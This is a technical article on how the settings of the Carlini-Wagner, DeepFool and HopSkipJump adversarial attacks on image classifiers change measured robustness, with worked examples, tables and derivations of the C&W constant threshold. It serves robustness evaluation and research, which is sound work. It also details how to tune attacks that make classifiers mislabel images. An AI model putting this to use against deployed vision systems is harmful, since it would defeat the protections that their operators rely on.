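# Hyperparameters of the Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and HopSkipJump attacks and the comparability of robustness results

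## What an attack measures and why its settings matter

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. A small, well-chosen change to the picture can make the classifier mislabel it even when a person sees no difference. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. The smaller the change needed, the less robust the classifier. Researchers estimate the size of that change by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. The result depends on both the classifier and how thoroughly the attack searches, which is partly determined by settings (hyperparameters) chosen by the person running it, such as the maximum number of steps.

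Carlini-Wagner (C&W), DeepFool and HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) are three widely used attacks. When two published robustness figures from these attacks differ, the difference may come from the classifiers or only from how the attacks were run.

### Distances and kinds of attack

An image is stored as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If x is the original image and x′ the changed one, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, max|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The two can differ greatly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Both distances also depend on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016)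 note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching one pixel from fully on to fully off counts as 1.0 under either measure, not 255.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the robustness of a classifier k at an image x as the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which k(x + r) ≠ k(x). Minimum-norm attacks, including C&W, DeepFool and HSJA, search for this smallest change and return a distance for each image. Fixed-budget attacks instead search for any error within a size limit ε set by the user, and return a yes or no for each image.

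Either kind of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where only a particular wrong label does. This choice affects the measured distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found a mean L2 distance of 1.36 when they counted the easiest wrong label for each image and 2.60 when they counted the hardest.

Attacks also need different kinds of access. C&W and DeepFool use gradients, which measure how the network's outputs respond to a small change in each pixel, and computing them requires access to the whole network. HSJA needs only the label that the classifier returns, which a user of an online service would see. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, call this the decision-based setting and count the queries, or requests for a label, that an attack makes.

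In outline, the three attacks work as follows.

- **C&W** minimises the sum of the distance and a penalty that stays positive until the label changes, with a constant c as the weight on the penalty. It repeats the minimisation for several values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example.
- **DeepFool** treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest decision boundary (the border between two labels) of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It also stretches the change by a small factor, the overshoot, so that the image ends up across the boundary.
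- **HSJA** starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, often far from the original, and pulls it towards the original until it reaches the boundary. There it estimates the gradient direction from the labels of many randomly perturbed copies, takes a step, and returns to the boundary for the next round.

### From a list of distances to a score

Running a minimum-norm attack on a test set produces a list of distances, one per image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines the success rate at ε as the share of images with a distance of at most ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that needs a larger change. An image that the classifier gets wrong before the attack has distance 0, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 is ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues attack only images that the classifier gets right, then calculate accuracy under attack as original accuracy × (1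 − success rate). If a classifier is right on 90% of images and the attack succeeds on half of those, both methods give 45%.

The median distance is the value of ε at which half of the attacks have succeeded. It is one point on the curve of accuracy against ε, and the same distances give the whole curve without further attack runs. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, one sorts the distances and computes the accuracy at each threshold. With a fixed-budget attack, the straightforward way to draw the same curve is to run the attack again for every ε. The whole curve is useful because the curves of two classifiers can cross, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, so the classifier that is more accurate at one threshold may be less accurate at a larger one.

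### An attack gives only an upper bound

Each distance in the list belongs to an actual adversarial example, so the true smallest distance can be no larger, though it may be smaller by an unknown amount. In symbols, d(x) ≥ ‖δ*(x)‖, where d(x) is the distance that the attack found and δ*(x) is the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. Whenever the true distance exceeds ε, the distance found does too, so measured robust accuracy can overestimate true robust accuracy on the same images but never underestimate it.

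Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and someone runs a badly set attack on them:

| Image | True smallest L2 distance | Distance the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| E | 2.0 | none |

Only D and E have no adversarial example within a threshold of 0.5, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. The attack found an adversarial example within 0.5 only for A, so its user reports 80%. At a threshold of 1.0, both columns happen to give 20%.

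The attack gap is the amount by which the distance an attack finds exceeds the true minimum. Measuring it requires knowing that minimum, which is hard to compute. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. Exact answers are possible for small networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verification program to find the provably smallest adversarial L-infinity change for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Where the program finished, the C&W distances were on average within 11.6% of the minimum, though in many single cases the minimum was 30% or 40% lower. They traced the gap to gradient descent settling in a local minimum.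 Random steps before the descent did not help much, so better settings would probably not have closed all of the gap. Marro and Lombardi pooled seven attacks on small networks and overestimated the true distances by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

Those reassuring figures come from small networks. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) compared C&W with their new attack on larger networks, most of them defended, and tried up to 96 settings of C&W. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, C&W gave a median L2 distance of 3.24 and the new attack gave 1.15. C&W therefore overestimated the median minimum distance by a factor of at least 2.8, since 1.15 is also an upper bound. On a second defended MNIST network, the medians were 2.78 and 1.62, so the first network appears more robust than the second under C&W but less robust under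 the new attack. On a third, the medians were nearly equal, at 1.09 and 1.07. If C&W overestimated by the same factor on every network, the ranking of models would not change, but these results suggest that the factor can vary enough to reverse it.

An attack can also fail on a model that is not robust. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that the distilled network's raw scores had grown so large that its gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so several of those attacks had no usable gradient. Their own attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target labels, its mean L2 distance was 2.2, compared with 1.76 without the defence.

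Brendel and colleagues write that good attacks can fail because of poor settings, too few steps or masked gradients (gradients that no longer lead towards an error). The person running the attack directly controls the first two. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, and Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, list default settings among the causes of overly optimistic evaluations. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran HSJA on one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The median L2 distance fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries per image to 0.13 after 20,000.

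Because the error is one-sided, we can compare two runs on the same image without knowing the true value. If both return valid adversarial examples, the smaller distance is the better estimate.

### Failed attacks and the mean

Image E in the table has no distance because the attack failed on it. Dropping E gives a mean of 0.6 over the other four images. The true mean over all five is 0.7, so the bad attack's mean is no longer an upper bound. The reported mean can fall further as the attack gets worse: if it also failed on C and D, the mean would be 0.45. Counting a failure as an infinite distance keeps the bound but makes the mean infinite. The median works better. With E counted as infinite, it is 0.7, which is higher than the true median of 0.4 but still an upper bound. The median becomes infinite only when more than half of the attacks fail.

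A mean distance taken only over successful attacks can make a weaker attack look stronger. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the penalty term in their attack. On MNIST, with the hardest target label and their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, a version computed from the network's output probabilities had a mean L2 distance of 2.93. The version they judged most effective, computed from the raw scores, had a mean of 6.03. The first looks twice as good on the means alone, but it succeeded on 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the second succeeded on all of them. They print the success rate beside each mean and note that below 100% success the "mean is for successful attacks only". *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) also divides the total distance by the number of successes. It ranks three attacks by mean distance at settings where each succeeded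 on at least 97% of images, so the dropped cases probably matter little.

In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues treat any failure of an attack with no distance limit as a sign that it was applied incorrectly, because in the worst case the attack could replace the image with a real picture of another class. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance. As an alternative, they suggest setting a maximum distance, stating it, and counting everything beyond it as a failure.

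### Where a setting comes from

A study that uses "the standard settings" of an attack may use the paper values, the authors' code values or the library defaults. The paper values are those in the original article, such as Carlini and Wagner's 20 search steps over c with 10,000 iterations each, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' overshoot of 0.02, and Chen and colleagues' initial 100 queries per gradient estimate. The authors' code values are those in the program the authors released, which may differ from those in the article. The library defaults are those that a third-party collection such as Foolbox, CleverHans or ART applies unless the user changes them.

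Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limited each to 2,000 passes through the network, and scored it by how close it came to the smallest distances that any of them had found. The fixed-budget attack APGD makes one random start in its original code and five in ART. The extra starts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller distances. On CIFAR-10, in the L1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes), the ART version scored 26% and the original 90.9%. The original code is not always stronger. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the version of APGD in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% in L2 and the original 36.2%. These two versions used different loss functions by default.

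## The Carlini-Wagner constant and its starting value

The constant c in the C&W attack weighs the penalty for not yet causing an error against the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack finds no error, and if it is too large, the attack finds one but often with a larger change than necessary. The right value differs between images and between models, so the attack tries several, starting from an initial constant set by the user. Each search step is a complete optimisation run at one value of c. A poor initial constant matters little if the attack runs many search steps, but it can ruin the attack if there are few.

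### The attack step by step

Carlini and Wagner published versions of their attack for three norms, of which the L2 version is the best known. Ideally it would find the smallest change that gives the image a chosen target label t while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cannot work with the label directly, because it jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition on the label with a function f that falls gradually as the image approaches the boundary:

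f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, the raw score that the network computes before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit. The confidence κ is normally 0, in which case f reaches 0 when the target label's logit equals the highest of the others. For an untargeted attack, f uses the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong labels.

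The attack then minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′).

To keep the pixels in range, the attack writes each one as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(ωᵢ) + 1) and optimises over ω. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every ω gives a valid image without clipping. The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster.

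The choice of logits over probabilities matters for c. With one of the penalties that Carlini and Wagner rejected, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the optimiser moving was therefore about a million times too large by the end. With logits, a single c can suit the whole path, because the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from the original to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

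### The search over c

For the L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner mention a "modified binary search" of 20 steps for the constant c, but give neither the update rule nor a starting value. The only starting value in the article, 10⁻⁴, is for the L0 attack, which minimises the number of changed pixels, and they give it only as an example of "a very low value". The L0 attack doubles c after each failure and stops at the first success.

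The L2 rule is in the program that accompanied the article. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts at c = 0.001, takes nine search steps by default, and updates c separately for each image:

- After a failure with no success so far, multiply c by 10.
- After a success, take the midpoint between the smallest c that has succeeded and the largest that has failed (or 0 if none has failed).
- After a failure that follows an earlier success, take the same midpoint with the lower end updated.

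Every search step starts from the original image and resets Adam's state. A step counts as a success if any of its iterations produced an adversarial example. The attack returns the adversarial example closest to the original image across all iterations of all steps, which does not necessarily come from the last c tried or the smallest c that succeeded.

If the user asks for ten or more steps, the last one repeats the smallest successful c. If every earlier step has failed for an image, the last step instead uses the initial upper bound of 10¹⁰. A nine-step search does not include this attempt.

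*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives the same rule as pseudocode, also starting at 0.001 and taking nine steps, but credits it to EAD, an attack that reused Carlini's code.

A comment in the program reads: "If binary_search_steps is large, the initial constant is not important." Whether five or nine steps are enough depends on how far the initial constant is from the values of c that work. For a linear model, we can calculate those values exactly.

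### The smallest constant that works

Suppose that the logits are linear functions of the pixels and that only one wrong label is in play. Let g be the lead of the correct label at the original image, and let w be the difference between the two labels' weight vectors, pointing in the direction that reduces the lead. A change δ lowers the lead by w·δ, so with κ = 0 the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(g − w·δ, 0).

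Among changes of length r, the one that lowers the lead most points along w. It reaches the classifier's boundary at r = g/‖w‖, the true smallest distance. Before the boundary, the objective is r² + c(g − r‖w‖). Its derivative, 2r − c‖w‖, is zero at r = c‖w‖/2.

If that point falls short of the boundary, the optimiser settles there and the label never changes. It falls short exactly when c is below

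c* = 2g/‖w‖².

For any c at or above c*, the sum decreases up to the boundary and increases beyond it, so its minimum lies on the boundary. In practice, the optimiser oscillates around that point, and some of its iterates land beyond the boundary and count as adversarial.

When c is below the threshold c*, the attack fails, stopping at a fraction c/c* of the way to the boundary. Above the threshold, the exact solution doesn't depend on c, so any harm from a large c must come from the optimiser.

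The threshold also rises with robustness. It is c* = 2d/‖w‖, where d = g/‖w‖ is the true distance, so for images with the same ‖w‖, c* is proportional to the change required.

Two details of the set-up change the threshold. With a positive confidence κ, the attack must push the image further, and the threshold becomes 2(g + κ)/‖w‖². If the objective uses the plain distance instead of its square, the threshold is 1/‖w‖. Carlini's program uses the square, but some articles print the objective with the plain distance, as Carlini and Wagner do in their general formulation. A reader who wants to reuse a published value of c therefore has to know which version the program minimised.

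### Rescaling the logits or the pixels

Because c* depends on g and w, rescaling the network's outputs or inputs changes it, even if the set of adversarial examples stays the same.

Multiplying all logits by T changes no labels and leaves the distance to the boundary the same, but it scales both g and ‖w‖ by T. The threshold c* = 2g/‖w‖² therefore becomes 2Tg/(T²‖w‖²), which is c*/T. Defensive distillation scales the logits in almost exactly this way. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. If all the logits grew in that proportion, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 83.

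Multiplying the pixel range by s, for example by 255 when a program stores pixels as 0 to 255, leaves the logits the same but reduces the effect of a one-unit change to 1/s of its former size. ‖w‖ therefore becomes ‖w‖/s and the threshold becomes s²c*, which is 65,025 times higher for s = 255. Many pipelines also divide the pixels by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If that deviation is 0.25 and the attack measures distance on the rescaled pixels, the threshold rises 16-fold.

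Carlini's program takes pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, a range as wide as 0 to 1, so the shift does not affect c. Another solution is to normalise the squared distance by the pixel range, which cancels the factor s². The attack in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* module does this. According to the module's documentation, the attack therefore differs from Carlini's program for any range other than 0 to 1.

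A different penalty can remove the dependence on T. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that a condition on the difference between two logits is not scale-invariant. They divide the difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that T cancels. They also avoid the search over c. The threshold c* is the Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, the weight at which the pull towards the original image balances the push across the boundary. Their attack estimates this multiplier as it runs and adjusts the weight at every iteration.

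### Four searches on one image

Take an image with g = 4 and ‖w‖ = 4. Its true distance is 1 and its threshold is 2 × 4/16 = 0.5. Assume that a search step succeeds whenever c is at least 0.5. Carlini's rule then produces these searches, with successful values in bold:

| Search | Values of c, in order | Smallest success |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps from 0.001 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, **1**, **0.55**, 0.325, 0.438, 0.494, **0.522** | 0.522 |
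| Five steps from 0.001 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, **1**, **0.55** | 0.55 |
| Five steps from 0.01 | 0.01, 0.1, **1**, **0.55**, 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Seven steps from 100 | **100**, **50**, **25**, **12.5**, **6.25**, **3.13**, **1.56** | 1.56 |

All four searches would return a distance of exactly 1 with a perfect optimiser. The first three should do about equally well with a real one, since each includes a constant within about 10% of the threshold. The search that starts at 100 succeeds at every step, but its constant never falls below three times the threshold.

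The rule raises the constant much faster than it lowers it. Correcting a start that is 1,000 times too low takes three failed steps, while correcting one that is 1,000 times too high takes ten halvings. In general, n steps from an initial constant c₀ can reach as high as c₀ × 10ⁿ⁻¹ but only as low as c₀/2ⁿ⁻¹. Starting too low is therefore better than starting too high, provided that there are enough steps to raise the constant.

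If the same network takes pixels from 0 to 255 and the distance is measured on that scale, the threshold becomes 0.5 × 65,025, or about 32,500. Five steps from 0.001 try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and all of them fail. Even at c = 10, the optimum lies only 0.03% of the way to the boundary. If all the network's images had similar thresholds, the attack's success rate would be zero, and the model would look perfectly robust because of the choice of units. Five steps from 0.01 stop at 100 and also fail. Nine steps from 0.001 succeed only at the ninth, with c = 100,000, which leaves no steps to refine it. Starting from 100 is now the best of the four options, because three of its seven steps succeed, at c = 100,000, 55,000 and 43,750.

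The logit rule can make a high starting value worse. If the network's logits were 100 times larger, the threshold on the original pixel scale would be 0.005. A seven-step search starting at 100 would still end at 1.56, more than 300 times the threshold.

### Why a large constant does harm

Plain gradient descent on the linear example, with a step size of 0.01, shows one part of the problem. With c = 1, the first step moves the image by 0.04. The change grows gradually until the image crosses the boundary at the 35th step, when the change has a length of 1.01. The image then stays close to the boundary. With c = 100, the first step has a length of 4, four times the distance needed. The penalty is now zero, so only the distance term acts, and it shrinks the change by 2% per step. The change still has a length of 1.82 after 40 steps and takes 69 steps in total to come down to 1.01.

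In a linear model, that delay is the only drawback. In a real network, the gradient changes from place to place, so the direction of the first steps matters as well. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the early steps too greedy, meaning that they go in whichever direction reduces f most easily, regardless of distance. Once the image has crossed the boundary, the distance term pulls it straight back along the same line towards the original. The image returns to the boundary at a point determined by the first gradient, but a curved boundary may pass much closer to the original somewhere else. With a small c, the image crosses in many short steps, and the attack can correct its direction on the way.

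Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so its first step is no larger at c = 100 than at c = 1. But after a stretch in which c · f dominated, that average stays high for a long time, so the weaker pull back towards the original has little effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports a related difficulty with the L-infinity version of C&W. It replaces the search with a fixed grid of constants, from 0.1 to 20 on MNIST and from 0.1 to 100 on CIFAR-10. It sets Adam's initial learning rate to 0.01/c, because keeping the initial rate for the c · f term constant proved critical for finding adversarial examples.

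The harm therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of iterations in each search step. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an overly large constant gives an adversarial example with more noise than necessary, which is a particular problem when the optimiser has few iterations.

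### Measured values of c

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and plotted the resulting L2 distance. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the distance grew.

The lower part of this curve matches the linear model, with thresholds for most images between 0.1 and 1. In the upper part, the distance grows with c, whereas the linear model's exact solution stays the same for every c above the threshold. This growth is evidence that the optimiser does worse as c increases. The experiment covers only one undefended network, so the range from 0.1 to 1 can't be assumed to hold for other networks.

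For each image, they also compared the distance at the smallest successful constant with the distance at the best constant. The two were within 5% of each other for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%. Because the smallest successful constant does not always give the shortest distance, it helps that the program keeps the closest example found in any step. This also gives longer searches an advantage that the table above does not show. Nine steps from 0.001 include three successes and five steps include two, so the longer search has one more chance of a good result, even though both get close to the threshold.

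Other MNIST models need a much wider range of constants. Rony and Hafemann's group ran C&W with nine search steps and recorded the best constant for each image, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of more than 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed larger constants than ordinary models did. The linear formula predicts this, because adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary and tends to flatten the gradients, and both raise c*. The best constant for an image can be well above its threshold, so these figures show the spread of useful values, not of thresholds.

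No single constant suits every image when the thresholds vary this much. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions that users can speed up the attack by fixing c and skipping the search. Fixing c at 1 would make the attack fail on every image with a higher threshold, and the constant would be needlessly large for images with the lowest thresholds.

A short search from a low start has a similar weakness. Five steps from 0.001 stop at c = 10, so the attack fails on any image whose threshold is higher. Because c* = 2d/‖w‖, these tend to be the images furthest from the boundary. The mean perturbation size over successes alone is then too low, because it leaves out the most robust images, and robust accuracy is too high. The effect is larger for defended models, whose thresholds are higher, so a short search can exaggerate the benefit of a defence.

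### Initial constants in later studies

The values in Carlini's program have become a convention. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes nine search steps for c, starting from 0.001, as the "common" settings, but it uses only 50 iterations per step, compared with 10,000 in the original article.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, chose very different initial constants: 100 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and 1 on CIFAR-10. They used seven search steps on MNIST and nine on the other two datasets. Each step had at most 200 iterations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. If the attack succeeded at every step, the smallest constant it tried was 1.56 on MNIST, 0.39 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.004 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST search, which is the one in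 the table above, therefore always stayed above 1, and Carlini and Wagner had found on their own MNIST network that distances already grow once c passes 1.

They tested a defence that detects adversarial images and restores the right label, and they report accuracy and detection scores but not distances. A high starting constant is mostly harmless when measuring accuracy, since large constants reliably produce errors. The attack cut accuracy from 99.28% to 0.58% on MNIST, and from 93.15% to zero on the stronger of two CIFAR-10 networks. On Fashion-MNIST, 10.5% of images kept their correct label, compared with none under another attack, SLIDE. The short search steps or the learning rate of 0.1 are more plausible causes of this than too small a constant, since c started at 100 and was raised after failures.

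The high starting value could matter more for detection. When Vacanti and Van Looveren increased the size of the changes made by FGSM, a simple fixed-budget attack, their detector separated adversarial from ordinary images slightly better. If starting at 100 made the C&W changes larger than necessary, it may also have made them easier to detect, though it is impossible to tell how much easier without the distances.

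In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) attacked MNIST networks with c starting at the conventional 0.001 and allowed to range from 0 to 10¹⁰, the same bounds as in Carlini's program. They adjusted c after every ten iterations, whereas Carlini's program adjusts it only after a complete optimisation run. They describe c as increasing after a success as well as after a failure, which is presumably a slip, since the search could then never lower c.

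Their results also show that factors other than c can strongly affect the outcome. On an undefended LeNet5-type network, the attack succeeded on 97% of images at a mean L2 distance of 2.08. When they ran it from ten random starting points near each image and kept the best result, the success rate rose to 100% and the mean distance fell to 0.94. Carlini and Wagner recommend such random starts in their article, but Carlini's program begins every search step at the original image.

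## Learning rate and run length in the Carlini-Wagner attack

For each value of c, the C&W attack runs the Adam optimiser with a set learning rate and maximum number of iterations. Neither setting is much use without the other, because Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per iteration, and the furthest a variable can travel in one search step is roughly the learning rate times the number of iterations. If this product is too small, the attack can't reach the nearest adversarial example. If the learning rate is too large, the attack can travel far enough, but its steps are too coarse for it to settle close to the boundary.

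### How far a pixel can move

Adam keeps two running averages for every variable: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. At each iteration it moves the variable by

α · m/√v,

where α is the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, m/√v is 1 or −1, so the step has length α however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks and the steps are shorter. A growing gradient can push the ratio above 1, but with Adam's usual averaging constants the excess is at most about 4% in the first ten iterations.

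The attack applies these steps to ω, which determines the pixel through x′ = ½(tanh(ω) + 1). At mid-grey, the pixel changes half as fast as ω. Ten iterations at a learning rate of 0.01 move ω by about 0.1, so a mid-grey pixel changes by at most about 0.05.

Near black and white, the tanh curve is almost flat. Pure black would require ω = −∞, so Carlini's L2 program shrinks the pixel range by one part in two million before converting it. Black then starts at ω = −7.6 and white at 7.6. To lighten a black pixel by 0.05, ω has to rise to −1.47, which takes about 610 iterations at 0.01. The table gives the change in a pixel if Adam raises ω by 0.01 at every iteration:

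| Starting value | 10 iterations | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (dark grey) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0 (black) | less than 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.99 |

For the first few hundred iterations, the attack can change only the grey pixels. This matters a lot on MNIST, where most of each picture is black.

The delay depends on how much the attack shrinks the pixel range, which articles rarely report. Carlini and Wagner mention the small shrinkage in a footnote but don't give its size. If the attack shrank the range by one part in a thousand, black pixels would start at ω = −3.8, and lightening them by 0.05 would take about 230 iterations instead of 610.

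Plain gradient descent would do much worse here, because the gradient with respect to ω at a black pixel is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the gradient with respect to the pixel. Adam cancels this factor by dividing by √v, but not completely, because it adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. When c is small, the gradient with respect to ω at a black pixel can be smaller than this constant, and the pixel then moves even more slowly than in the table.

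### Why large images need smaller steps

In Adam's first iteration, m/√v is 1 or −1 for practically every variable, so even pixels that hardly affect the label move by the full amount that the tanh curve allows. For a mid-grey image stored as n numbers, the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 has an L2 length of 0.005 × √n. That is 0.28 for an image of CIFAR-10 size (3,072 numbers) and 2.6 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 numbers). Real pictures also contain dark and bright pixels, which move less, so their first steps are somewhat shorter.

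These lengths are large compared with the distances the attack is meant to find. In the paper that introduced DDN, a rival attack, Rony and colleagues ran C&W at length on undefended networks and found median distances of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet. On such networks, the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 can be several times too long, and the attack spends the rest of the run shrinking the perturbation. The same learning rate is thus too low for a short run on MNIST and probably too high for a short run on ImageNet.

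A grid search by Rony and colleagues fits this account. They limited C&W to 100 iterations in total, either in one run with a fixed c or in four search steps of 25. For each dataset they tried five learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and seven constants from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the pair with the lowest median distance in targeted attacks.

On MNIST, the best learning rate was 0.1 for the single run of 100 iterations and 0.5 for the four search steps of 25 iterations each. To lighten a black pixel by 0.05, ω has to change by 6.1, which requires at least 0.061 per iteration over 100 iterations and 0.25 over 25. Only the iterations within one search step count, because each step starts again from the original image. The best rates are the smallest in the grid that meet these requirements, assuming that the version of the program used in these tests starts black pixels at about the same ω.

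On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best learning rate for both arrangements was 0.01, the lowest in the grid. A lower rate might have done better, so the results may understate how strong short C&W runs can be on these datasets.

Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the guide to the released code, writes that changing each setting in one direction makes the attack strictly stronger, while changing it in the other makes the attack more efficient. For the learning rate, this can hold only with plenty of iterations. Carlini is more careful in the comments of the L2 program, noting that lower rates give better results but converge more slowly, and that with too few iterations the user must choose a high rate and accept poor results. With 100 iterations on MNIST, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 made the attack weaker.

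### The original budget

Carlini and Wagner run 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for each image and target label. In a footnote, they report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, and that they ran 10,000 "for completeness". They measured this while comparing penalty terms on ordinary networks, so it is weak evidence about defended ones.

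The 1,000 iterations are also hard to reuse because the article does not state the attack's learning rate. It lists learning rates of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, but these are for training the classifiers, and a reader could easily mistake them for attack settings. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) also noticed that the attack's learning rate was missing.

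Carlini and Wagner's code sets the learning rate to 0.01 in both the L2 program and the L0 program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016). At that rate, ω can change by up to 10 in 1,000 iterations, enough to turn a black pixel almost white, so the footnote is plausible if the experiments used the same value. At 0.001, ω could change by only 1 in 1,000 iterations, and black pixels would stay black.

### Early stopping

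The attack may run fewer iterations than the maximum. Carlini's L2 program has an option that checks the objective after every tenth of the maximum and ends the search step unless the objective has fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check. The option is off in one published copy of the program. Carlini describes an option of the same name in the L0 program as stopping at the first valid solution, which is a very different rule for an attack that is meant to keep shrinking the change. An article that mentions "early stopping" should therefore state which rule it used.

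The L2 rule adds up the objective over all images in a batch, so the whole batch stops together and an image's distance can depend on which other images share its batch. The rule can also stop too soon in two situations:

- **Slow starts.** Suppose that an image contains only pure black and white pixels, and that the user allows 1,000 iterations at 0.01. After 100 iterations, every pixel has changed by at most about 0.000002. The objective has then typically fallen by much less than 0.01%, so the search step ends before the attack has really begun. Ordinary MNIST digits have grey edges, which probably prevent this.
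- **Large constants.** The very first check compares the objective with one million. Three images with c = 100,000 and a lead of 4 for the correct logit start at 1.2 million, so the program gives up after a single iteration and records a failure for that value of c.

Rony and colleagues ran C&W with early stopping and nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each. Out of a possible 90,000 gradients, the attack computed 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and an average of 21,309 on ImageNet. If their version kept Carlini's early-stopping rule, each step that stops early runs for a multiple of 1,000 iterations plus one. The counts then imply that all nine steps stopped early on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST seven stopped early and two were still making progress late in the run.

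### Short runs compared with long ones

These experiments also show how much a short run increases the distance C&W finds. DDN, the rival attack, keeps the changed image on a sphere around the original instead of using a constant c. It shrinks the radius by 5% whenever the image is adversarial and enlarges it by 5% whenever it is not. Rony and colleagues used the same DDN settings throughout but tuned the short C&W runs to each dataset. They describe the long C&W run as using the original settings, but it has nine search steps rather than the article's 20, and an initial constant of 0.01 rather than the code's 0.001.

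The table gives the median L2 distance in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. All the networks were undefended, and every attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of images.

| Attack and budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 4 search steps of 25 | 1.740 | 0.154 | 1.338 |
| C&W, 1 run of 100 | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
| C&W, 9 search steps of up to 10,000 | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
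| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 |

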